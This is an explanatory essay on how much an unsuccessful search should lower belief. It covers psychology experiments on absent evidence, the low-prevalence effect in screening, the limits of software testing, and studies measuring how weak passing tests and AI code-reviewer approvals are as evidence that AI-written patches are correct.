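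Tuzet makes a similar distinction between not knowing whether there are footprints in the snow and knowing that there are none. The distinction is important, but it does not separate complete lists from other completed searches. A person who has looked at the snow knows that it holds no footprints, and a rater knows that the tests reported no fault. In every completed search, people know that the thing is not in the data they have. With the World Cup list they are also sure that the data are complete, which makes P(n | h) equal to 0. Hinton can keep the name for cases where it is above 0, but the kind of reasoning is the same at 0, so a reader who begins to wonder whether the list is up to date has not switched to another kind of argument.

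Hinton also disputes Oaksford and Hahn's claim that the closed-world assumption is rarely justified in the real world. He thinks complete lists are extremely common and gives the example of an attendance list, which he believes justifies him in assuming that any student who didn't sign was absent. Such lists are common, but a small gap can matter more than he allows. Suppose that 90 percent of students attend and 2 percent of those forget to sign. A student whose name is missing then has a 15 percent chance of having been in class. The list is reliable enough for most purposes, but not for expelling someone. Hinton and his opponents can agree on all the facts about attendance lists and still disagree about whether treating one as closed is "justified", because that depends on the prior probability and on what is at stake.

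Hinton's most useful point is that sources can be incomplete in different ways. We may know that relevant data are missing, we may only suspect it, or the data may be unlimited, so that nobody could ever collect them all. He believes the strength of the argument depends on which of these is the case, how much data we have, and how hard people have looked.

He thinks a known gap makes the argument look very weak. If one year on the World Cup list is blank, he doubts that we would even presume that Poland has never won. But if Poland had one chance in thirty of being the missing winner, the conclusion is still 97 percent probable. Walton's argument about Aristotle is much weaker because the lost works could easily have covered the subject. The strength of such arguments depends on how likely the fact is to lie in the gap, which is often easiest to estimate when we know about the gap.

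The argument also need not be weak when there is no limit to the data that could be collected. Hinton gives the example of a new drug, which nobody can test on all future patients. But by the rule of three, if 30,000 patients take the drug without a serious reaction, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk of such a reaction is at most one in 10,000. This holds however many people take the drug later, provided that the patients tested resemble them. Hinton reaches much the same practical conclusion, that a drug can never be perfectly safe but can be safe enough.

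He finds it hardest to assess a source that may or may not be complete. He thinks people must then either treat the data as complete and deduce the answer, or treat them as incomplete and settle for an argument from ignorance. The graded model does not force this choice. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a record is complete and a 20 percent chance that half of its entries are missing. The probability that a true fact is absent from it is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and a search that finds nothing lowers a prior of 30 percent to about 4 percent. Someone who later learns that half of the entries really are missing should raise that to 18 percent. The hard part, as with the beacons of Flight 447, is realistically estimating the chance that the record is incomplete.

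## How people judge arguments from negative evidence

Psychologists have studied how much people's beliefs actually change after an unsuccessful search, which may differ from how much they should change. They have mostly asked people to rate short written arguments, but have also given them card problems, court cases and images to search.

### Rating other people's arguments

In an experiment in Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 paper, participants read dialogues on two topics in which one character tries to persuade another. As Bayes' theorem predicts, participants found the arguments more convincing when the speaker cited 50 tests rather than one, when the evidence was positive rather than negative, and when the listener already believed the conclusion more strongly.

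Hahn and colleagues saw some weaknesses in this experiment. It covered only two topics, the difference between one test and 50 was too obvious to miss, and people do not say "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects." They therefore ran another experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, using dialogues about privatizing public transport, cloning, international environmental laws, and the roles of nature and nurture in language. In one dialogue, Adam says he is fairly convinced that privatization is beneficial. Brenda tells him that he can be certain, because she read an interview in which a non-governmental research body said so.

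In other versions, Adam only "sort of believed" the claim, Brenda's source was a television interview with people in the street, or the claim was that privatization is not beneficial. Each participant read every version of every topic and rated how convinced Adam should now be on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What varied | Higher average | Lower average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | reliable, 5.58 | unreliable, 3.21 | 2.37 |
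| Argument | positive, 4.53 | negative, 4.27 | 0.26 |
| Listener's prior belief | stronger, 4.47 | weaker, 4.32 | 0.15 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the source mattered about nine times as much as whether the argument was positive or negative. Participants who read all the versions could see what the experimenters had changed, and may have responded to that.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how people judge failed searches than it appears. The conclusion in the negative version was that privatization is not beneficial. If Brenda's source said so, she was reporting a denial rather than a search that found nothing. The arguments in the 2004 experiment, where speakers cited drug tests, are closer to arguments from a failed search.

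Even for real searches, it is hard to tell whether the advantage of positive evidence is the right size. In these dialogues the listener begins equally convinced of the conclusion whether it is positive or negative. The condition that earlier applied only at a prior of 0.5 therefore applies here too, and whether an alarm should be more convincing than a pass depends only on sensitivity and specificity. Nobody told the participants how sensitive or specific the sources were, so a difference of 0.26 could be too large, too small or about right.

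The ratings also can't be read as probabilities. Someone who is fairly convinced of a claim and then hears a weak argument for it should end up at least as convinced as before, yet the average rating for the unreliable sources was 3.21, well below the middle of the scale. Participants were probably rating how good Brenda's argument was, not how confident Adam should be after combining it with what he already believed. That would also help explain why Adam's prior belief made so little difference.

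In their 2007 paper, Hahn and Oaksford extended the experiments to two more textbook fallacies: the circular argument, which assumes what it is supposed to prove, and the slippery slope argument, which opposes a step on the grounds that it will lead to something worse. They tested whether people's ratings of all three fallacies respond to the factors a Bayesian account predicts, and concluded that such accounts can cover everyday argument more generally. This strengthens their explanation of the argument from ignorance, because it did not need a separate theory.

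### Right order, wrong amount

People can rank arguments correctly and still badly misjudge how strong each one is. In the earlier example of a check that catches half of all faults, five independent clean results lower the probability of a fault from 30 to 1.3 percent. Someone who lowered it to 25 percent after one result and 20 percent after five would correctly rank five results above one, but would overestimate the remaining risk about fifteenfold after five. In the dialogue experiments, this response would still count as a success for the Bayesian account.

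The ratings also cannot show that people are right to find an argument strong. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that this would be an inference from "is" to "ought", and that it would fail even if most people shared the intuition. Hahn instead bases the standard on the requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which probability theory makes precise. The 2005 paper had used the ratings both to test how well people reason and as a source of intuitions about what good reasoning is. The same ratings cannot serve both purposes, since people who helped to set a standard will naturally seem to meet it.

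A fairer test tells people how sensitive a search was and then compares their judgments with the right answer. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017) came close to this with a simulated criminal trial in which investigators had looked for gunshot residue on a defendant accused of firing a gun and found none. In the first experiment, 115 undergraduates served on juries, and they were less likely to convict when the test had a high chance of detecting residue than when it had a low chance. Expert testimony made no difference, whether it stressed the value of the negative result or warned that it was inconclusive.

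In the second experiment, which used 420 people called for jury service, the test had a 0, 50, 60, 90 or 100 percent chance of detecting residue on someone who had fired. Suppose the other evidence makes it 80 percent probable that the defendant fired, and the test never finds residue on someone who did not. A negative result should then leave the probability at 80, 67, 62, 29 or 0 percent, respectively, so most of the fall comes as the chance of detection rises from 60 to 100 percent.

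The jurors were more likely to convict at 0 or 50 percent than at 100, but verdicts did not differ among the middle groups. Thompson and colleagues suggest that jurors may use "a fairly crude metric", giving a negative result no weight if the test could not have worked, a lot if it could not have failed, and a moderate amount otherwise.

Verdicts are only a rough measure of belief, however. A juror who convicts only when more than 90 percent sure would acquit at both 62 and 29 percent, so the verdict would not show whether the juror noticed the difference. With about 84 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, jurors who treated detection rates of 60 and 90 percent alike would be ignoring a large change in the evidence. A negative result divides the odds that the defendant fired by 2.5 at the lower rate and by 10 at the higher one.

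Other experiments, including those on faint praise and the silent politician described earlier, have compared people's judgments with numerical predictions. The predictions for the politician fitted the group averages very well, but large individual errors can cancel out in an average. If half the participants revise their beliefs too much and half too little, the average may still match the prediction.

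### Refusing to conclude anything

Some people say they would not draw any conclusion from missing evidence. Cummings surveyed 879 members of the British public about four kinds of reasoning, including the argument from ignorance. Participants read passages about topics such as a vaccine, an asthma drug and a food additive. One woman wrote that "no evidence that the vaccine was unsafe" did not make her confident that it was safe. Another read that there was no evidence that scrapie, a sheep disease, could pass to humans, and answered that she therefore didn't know.

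Cummings thinks that these people demand too much of knowledge, and finds the same fault in philosophers such as Richard Robinson, who wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good reason for suspending judgment but not for taking a side. But some of the remarks she quotes are reasonable. A man considering a food additive that had been widely used for 40 years and tested many times wrote, "That suggests safety, but doesn't constitute proof of it". He accepts the inference and denies only that it is conclusive, as a Bayesian would.

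The woman who doubted the vaccine may simply have wondered whether anyone had looked for harm. The remarks also illustrate attitudes without showing how common those attitudes are. To find out whether people reject negative evidence as such, survey researchers would have to tell respondents how thorough the search had been and check whether they still refused to draw a conclusion.

### Noticing what isn't there

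In all these studies, somebody points out the absence. Outside the laboratory, people often have to notice it themselves, which is harder. Hsu and Chater (2009), in *Learning absence exceptions to general rules*, use the example of a man who never wears brown ties. His colleagues see a different tie every day, and they can't detect the pattern from any single day.

An absence like this could mean that the event can happen but hasn't yet, or that it never happens. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, reasoned that the choice between these explanations should depend on how surprising the absence is. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that a colleague refuses to wear some color, and you have seen him in 20 randomly chosen ties, none of them that color. If one tie in ten is normally that color, the chance of this happening by luck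 is 12 percent, and the probability that he avoids the color rises to 30 percent. If three ties in ten are normally that color, the chance of it happening by luck is less than 0.1 percent, and the probability that he avoids the color rises to over 98 percent.

In two experiments, Hsu and colleagues varied how much people should expect an absence and asked them about patterns in the data. People could tell coincidental absences from those that revealed a pattern, and their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. This is encouraging because the participants judged the data directly instead of rating someone else's argument.

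People do much worse when an absence competes with something they can see. They tend to give more weight to what is present than to what is missing, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) tested this with problems that have a known right answer. An experimenter picks one of two 100-card decks at random and draws a card from it. Participants know how many cards in each deck carry each of four or five letters, and they learn which of these letters are on the drawn card and which are not. They then choose the deck that the card probably came from, or answer that both are equally likely.

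An absent letter can matter more than a present one. Suppose that 80 cards in deck 1 and 40 in deck 2 have a B, that 90 in deck 1 and 40 in deck 2 have a C, and that the letters are independent. If the card has a B but no C, the B favors deck 1 by two to one. But only 10 cards in deck 1 lack a C, compared with 60 in deck 2, so the missing C favors deck 2 by six to one. Together they make deck 2 three times as likely as deck 1, though someone who looked only at the B would choose deck 1.

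In the actual problems, the present and absent letters always pointed to different decks. Cherubini and colleagues ran three studies with 42 students each. In the first, participants answered about 66 percent of the problems correctly when the present letters pointed to the correct deck, but only about 33 percent when the absent letters did, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

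In the first study, the students were told how many cards carried each letter, as in the example. They might have neglected the missing letters because they had to work out how many cards lacked each one. Cherubini and colleagues therefore gave both numbers in the second study, and only the number of cards without the letter in the third. The students still got only about a quarter of the problems right when the absent letters pointed to the correct deck. They did give the absent letters some weight, since they chose the deck favored by the present letters more often when it was the right one. But they were far more accurate when the present letters favored the correct deck, and students who relied more on the present letters were also more confident.

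People seem more sensible in the dialogue experiments, perhaps because the negative evidence there is the whole argument, as when a speaker says that tests of a drug found no side effects. In the card problems, participants had to weigh negative evidence against positive evidence, and they gave the missing letters too little weight even though they knew exactly which ones were missing.

Cherubini and colleagues connect the neglect of absent evidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief by favoring evidence for it. People often test a belief by looking for things they would expect to see if it were true. This is sensible as long as they lower their confidence when they don't find those things. If they neglect absences, their confidence will rise when they find what they expected but hardly fall when they don't.

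The evidence from professional settings is more mixed. Cherubini and colleagues mention a 1981 study of doctors with real patients, which found no significant tendency to undervalue absent symptoms. The researchers warned that the doctors could have been responding to other symptoms that were present whenever these were absent. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Eerland, Post and colleagues, 2012) found that people reading a criminal case file remembered and used forensic evidence less when investigators had failed to find it than when they had found it. Eerland and Rassin (2012) only partly confirmed the effect when they asked law students to judge a case about a fistfight.

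### Missing branches

People can also overlook a whole category of possible causes. Engineers draw *fault trees*, branching diagrams of the ways a system could fail. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how often each branch would be to blame. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved the probability of those branches to the one for all other causes. They moved only a small part of it there and gave the rest to the causes still shown.

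This mistake makes a clean check seem like stronger evidence than it is. In the earlier example, a clean review of six of a program's ten modules left a 16.5 percent probability of a fault. A rater whose list showed only those six modules would assume that the review had covered everything and calculate 4.1 percent. The rater would be using the same formula but leaving out the four unreviewed modules, where a fault could still be.

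*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a study of how consumers judge products, notes that people usually overlook missing information unless something alerts them to it. Earlier studies successfully alerted people by having them rate every feature of a product, including those the description left out, before giving an overall opinion. By the same logic, a review report that lists the modules nobody opened should be harder to misread than one that lists only the modules that passed.

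### When there is rarely anything to find

So far, people have only judged the results of searches with a fixed sensitivity. When a person does the searching, the sensitivity can depend on how often there is something to find. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1 percent of images as when they appeared in 50 percent.

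WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, illustrates the effect with figures from Wolfe's laboratory. If 20 of 40 bags contain weapons, a typical participant misses about four of them. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine, even though the weapons are no better hidden.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the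 later session. A special reading session differs from ordinary work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but the laboratory results suggest that it explains much of it.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Boredom alone can't explain such results. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets during the same search and missed the rarer one more often, though boredom should have affected both.

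When targets are rare, a searcher might miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, an ability psychologists measure with a number called d′, or because they demand more evidence before reporting a target, which psychologists call a stricter *criterion*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people's criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on d′. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but sensitivity in the earlier sense does fall, because searchers miss more of the targets.

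The average of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But almost any plausible correction would leave a substantial effect, and Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable when weapons are rare, since Bayes' theorem implies that improbable things require more evidence. Of Wolfe's 1,000 bags, 20 contained weapons. Suppose a screener who is used to frequent weapons misses four of them and raises false alarms on 20 percent of the harmless bags, which makes 196 false alarms and 200 errors in all. A screener with the same d′ and a stricter criterion would miss 8.5 weapons on average but raise false alarms on only about 7 percent of the harmless bags,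 which makes about 66 false alarms and 75 errors in all. The stricter screener would be doing better if all errors were equally bad, but missing a weapon is far worse than opening a bag unnecessarily.

The shift also makes a searcher's alarms stronger evidence, and passes weaker evidence, as targets become rarer. An alarm from the first screener multiplies the odds of a weapon by 4, while one from the stricter screener multiplies them by about 8.5. A pass from the first screener divides the odds by 4, but a pass from the stricter one divides them by only 2.2.

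Someone who relies on a clean result therefore has to consider both how much rarer errors have become and whether the reviewer now misses a larger share of them, since these changes have opposite effects on the result's reliability. Suppose an AI system improves, so that 3 percent of its functions are wrong instead of 30 percent. The human reviewer used to catch 80 percent of the wrong functions and wrongly flag 5 percent of the correct ones. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same and if the miss rate rises from 20 to 50 percent, the same factor as the radiologists' did. For simplicity, the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

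| Wrong functions per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Wrong functions that pass | Chance that a passing function is wrong | A pass divides the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.80 | 60 | 8.3% | 4.75 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.65% | 4.75 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 1.6% | 1.9 |

The accepted code is better than before in either case, because the fall in the prior outweighs the fall in sensitivity. But with the less sensitive reviewer, a tenfold drop in faults cuts the number that get through only fourfold, and the rater who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.8 underestimates the remaining risk by more than half. None of these experiments involved reading code, so the size of the drop in sensitivity is only an illustration. An automated test suite, unlike a person, applies the same standard however rare faults are.

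This complicates the advice to measure sensitivity by planting faults. If half the functions a tester gives a reviewer have planted faults, the reviewer will probably catch a larger share of faults than in normal work. If Evans and colleagues had measured only the special session, they would have estimated a miss rate of 12 percent for a clinic where it was 30 percent. Adding known cases so slowly that the overall rate of cases hardly changes, as they did, gives a more accurate estimate but takes months.

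Feedback also affects how searchers decide. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in studies that told people after each image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing there, which probably encourages people to keep answering that way. Many workplaces give little immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. When people classify things one at a time without feedback, the effect can even reverse, so that they start to count borderline cases as members of a category when it becomes rare. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious fault and never learns which objections were justified might likewise start to object to trivial faults.

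Researchers have had trouble reducing the number of missed targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. This also increased false alarms, as expected if it relaxed the criterion without improving d′. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets among the images did not improve detection over having two people read each one. Offering rewards for rare targets reduced the effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. An employer could use rewards or bursts of planted faults to make reviewers less reluctant to report problems, but would also get more complaints about correct work.

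## AI-written code in which no fault was found

Before a rater accepts AI-written code, it has usually passed a test suite, and then a person or an AI model has read it and reported no fault. Both are negative results, and the probability of a fault after the tests is the prior for the review.

Programmers have long doubted how much even passing tests are worth. They like to quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

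### How much of Dijkstra's remark survives

Dijkstra's example was a computer at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at 2^14 per second the machine would have needed about 30,000 years to do them all. Any shorter test tries only some of the cases, and Dijkstra warned that it would miss whole classes of critical ones.

The Bayesian account accepts this, but here too a clean result is much stronger evidence against common faults than against rare ones. Suppose the testers had run random multiplications for a day, about 1.4 billion of them, and seen no error. They would almost certainly have caught a fault that affects one multiplication in a million, but they would have had only about one chance in 13 million of catching a fault that affects a single pair of numbers.

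Dijkstra was also right that large programs need very reliable parts. If a program has N parts, and each is independently correct with probability p, the program is correct with probability p^N. In the earlier example, a function that passed the check still had an 8.3 percent chance of being wrong. A program made of 20 such functions has an 18 percent chance of having no faults.

Dijkstra went too far when he said in the *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly is to prove it correct. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) objects that testing leads to probable conclusions, and that the probability that faults are present depends on the probability that they are absent, and vice versa. If a failed test makes a fault more probable, a passed test must make it less probable. The change can be large. In an example from *Bayesian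 Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016), only one program in 100 is free of a certain kind of error, and an automatic analyzer gives the right answer 99 percent of the time whether or not the error is there. A clean report raises the probability that a program is free of the error from 1 to 50 percent, which is still too low for anyone to rely on the program.

Dijkstra knew of exceptions to his rule, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A programmer can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the function is right for one member of a class it is right for every member, and then test one input from each class. The proof gives each test a sensitivity of 1 for its class. Wayne adds that a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification. If the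 specification is wrong, the proof can still succeed.

Tests can share a blind spot too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the procedure for generating test inputs may systematically avoid the ones that cause failures. A few failures can then help restore confidence, presumably because they show that the tests can find faults.

### When all the tests pass

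Researchers can measure how well passing tests indicates that AI-written code is correct, because the tests in a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, have been strengthened. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a problem report and the code from before the developers' fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the grader then runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-Pass tests failed before the official fix and should now pass, while Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass. The benchmark counts the problem as solved if every test passes.

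The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to catch every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to change how Django hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so a correct patch must first convert a numeric password to text. The original test tried only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

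Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. First, an AI model wrote new tests for each problem, loosened those that required incidental details of the official fix, and added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. In the second stage, a model wrote plausible but wrong versions of the official fix that passed the original tests. Whenever one also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to catch it.

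The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but not the edge cases. The first stage exposed wrong patches for 198 of the 500 problems, and the two stages together did so for 251. Many faults had therefore escaped tests that ran the relevant code, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does.

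The agent with the highest original score solved 78.8 percent of the problems according to the original tests and 62.2 percent according to the stronger ones. Out of 1,000 of its patches, 212 would fail the original tests, 166 would pass them but fail the stronger ones, and 622 would pass both. If the stronger tests classify every patch correctly, 378 patches are wrong and the original tests detect 212 of them, a sensitivity of 56 percent. Passing the original tests then lowers the probability that a patch is wrong from 38 percent to 21 percent. This is some evidence that the patch is correct, so Dijkstra's "never" is too strong here, but a rater who read "all tests pass" as "correct" would be wrong about one in five of the patches that passed.

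A search for gaps in a test suite has its own sensitivity and can miss gaps that exist. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same tests, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, and anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the tests were nearly sound.

Other benchmarks have tests that check even less. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) examined 230 Java problems and found nine for which a function with an empty body passed every test. For another 17, returning a fixed value such as zero was enough.

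Stronger tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems, found such tests among the ones they had added for 53, and revised or removed them. They call this a false alarm rate of 10.6 percent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 out of 500 is a share of problems, not of correct patches. Without those 53 problems, 1,683 patches, or 15 percent, are still rejected. Judging reviewers depends heavily on whether all of these rejections are fair.

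### When an AI reviewer also finds nothing

Companies increasingly have a second AI model review each patch before they accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang tested three Anthropic models as reviewers: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from largest to smallest. They used 90 Django patches written by AI agents, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. By the stronger tests, with some corrections, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

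Each model reviewed every patch three times, once each at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the stronger tests. They were told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered to how the code works.

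This design measures the right sensitivity, because someone who reviews code after testing needs to catch the faults the tests missed, and these may be harder to find than faults in general.

Shen and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses for Opus before its main reviews began. They chose their hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory. The preregistered tests supported two of the three hypotheses. Opus accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, and it did nearly as well at medium effort as at high. The third hypothesis, that medium effort would be 30 percent cheaper, was not supported, because the saving was 20 percent.

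The table gives the results for each setting. In the last column, the starting probability that a patch is wrong is 16.7 percent, which is the share of passing Django patches that the stronger tests reject across 39 agents.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | A pass divides the odds of a fault by | Chance that an accepted patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
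| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 1.4 | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 2.0 | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 2.1 | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 1.4 | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 1.5 | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 1.9 | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 1.2 | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 1.3 | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 1.7 | 10.3% |

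Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews, a false acceptance rate of 59 percent. They rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, a false alarm rate of 9 percent. Fifteen reviews without a usable verdict count as rejections. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, for wrong patches relative to correct ones, is therefore 0.586 / 0.914, or 0.64.

Out of 1,000 incoming patches, 167 are wrong and 833 are correct. The reviewers accept about 98 of the wrong ones and 762 of the correct ones, so 11.4 percent of the 860 accepted patches are wrong. On average, acceptance lowers the probability of a fault from 16.7 percent to 11.4 percent. Even at the best setting, Opus at high effort, acceptance lowers it only to 8.8 percent, about half the original figure. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, about a third of those that Opus accepted at high effort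 would still be wrong.

Rejections were much stronger evidence than acceptances. Reviews of wrong patches ended in rejection 41 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for reviews of correct ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.8, while an acceptance divides them by only 1.6. A rejected patch has a 49 percent chance of being wrong. A team benefits more from following up such a reviewer's objections than from relying on its approval.

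The models also tended to miss the same wrong patches, so pooling their reviews would help less than pooling independent ones. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their verdicts had been independent, their rejections would have overlapped on about 14 patches, but they overlapped on 22.

### Approvals without any thinking

Shen and colleagues noticed that some reviews at low effort involved almost no checking. Opus approved 18 patches without producing any of the intermediate reasoning that these models usually write before they answer. These approvals were still evidence that a patch was correct. Opus gave them to 12 of the 35 correct patches and only 6 of the 55 wrong ones, so an approval without thinking divided the odds of a fault by about 3. When Opus did think at low effort, it approved 21 of the correct patches (60 percent)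 and 31 of the wrong ones (56 percent), so those approvals were almost no evidence.

Anthropic says that at lower effort a model may skip thinking on problems it judges simple. Simple patches are probably more often right, so the model's decision to skip the check could itself be evidence that the patch is right. This result comes from 18 reviews and may not hold elsewhere. It is also not a reason to ask for less thinking, since Opus accepted far fewer wrong patches at medium and high effort.

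### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

The calculation above assumes that the stronger tests correctly identify wrong patches. For 52 of the 55 patches, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the problem report required what the failing test checked. It answered yes for 6, no for 32 and "unclear" for 14. The other 3 had no failing test, and Shen and colleagues had counted them as wrong after comparing them with the official fix.

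The reviewers did better where the requirement was clear. They accepted the 6 clearly wrong patches in 17 of 54 reviews (31 percent) and the 32 disputed patches in 188 of 288 (65 percent). Some of the acceptances of disputed patches may well have been correct.

Suppose that all 32 disputed patches are fine, and that disputed patches are as common among all incoming patches as in this sample. Then only 7 percent of incoming patches are wrong, and 4 percent of the patches that reviewers accept are wrong. The prior probability of a fault is much lower on this reading, but the strength of the reviewers' evidence changes only slightly, since an acceptance still divides the odds of a fault by only 1.8.

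A single model, the same one that Shen and colleagues were testing, judged the 32 patches, and no human checked its judgments. Without the disputed patches, the benefit of more effort no longer reaches the required level of significance for any of the models. Shen and colleagues also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews. They checked every label against written rules, not only those that disagreed with a reviewer, which reduces the risk of bias toward the reviewers. The corrections lowered the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted at high effort from 55 percent to 45 percent.

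Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem report, it could reproduce about two thirds of the fix lines that it could not have copied from the report. But at high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31 percent for other problems. It may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking what the code did, though the problems with memorable fixes may also have been harder to review. Either way, the rates could differ for new private code.

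Two of the three researchers have a stake in the topic. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review every patch, and Zhang is a member of the project. This is a reason for caution, but their main conclusion, that no setting is a strong safeguard against wrong patches, does little to promote such a tool.

### Defects that the reviewer described and passed

A reviewer can accept a wrong patch because it misses the defect, or because it notices the defect but decides it doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues had AI models read the comments that came with the 290 wrong acceptances. In 111 of them (38 percent), the reviewer had described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it had partly described it. Of all 290 reviews, 163 raised a specific concern about how the code worked, 21 only hedged, and 106 raised no concern.

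The reviewers fully described the defect in 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches (52 percent), including 146 in which they rejected the patch. They rejected the patch in only 41 percent of the 495. So they noticed defects more often than their verdicts suggest, and a rater who looks only at the verdict misses some of what they found. More effort may work partly by changing what reviewers decide is important, since the number of rejections that named the defect rose with effort in every model.

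A reviewer that misses a defect needs better tools or more information. One that describes the defect but passes the patch anyway may need clearer instructions about what to reject, or may be right that nobody asked for the missing behavior. Many of these cases probably involve the 32 disputed patches, but Shen and colleagues did not determine how many.

A pass with no concerns should be better evidence than a pass with a specific concern, but we can't calculate how much better, because Shen and colleagues did not have the comments on accepted correct patches coded. Only 21 percent of the reviews of wrong patches ended in a pass with no concerns. If half of the reviews of correct patches ended that way, such a pass would divide the odds of a fault by 2.3. The factor would be smaller if the reviewer raised concerns about nearly everything, because it would then rarely pass correct patches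 without concerns either.

### Which faults AI reviewers miss

Crupi and colleagues tested eight older models as judges of code in an earlier study. They gave each model a function's description and a candidate solution, but no tests. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, judged half of the wrong solutions correct. That is not far from the rates for the 2026 models, but the comparison gives little evidence about progress, because a test suite had already failed to detect the faults in the 2026 study, which was not true of most faults in the earlier one.

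Whether a reviewer catches a fault depends heavily on whether it is visible in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments with small Python functions that each contained one planted bug. In every run, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends one step too early or a leap year rule that gets centuries wrong. Other functions broke a professional convention, for instance by using a fixed 365-day year to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. For these, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the function and the model. A reviewer that doesn't know the convention won't find the fault by rereading the code.

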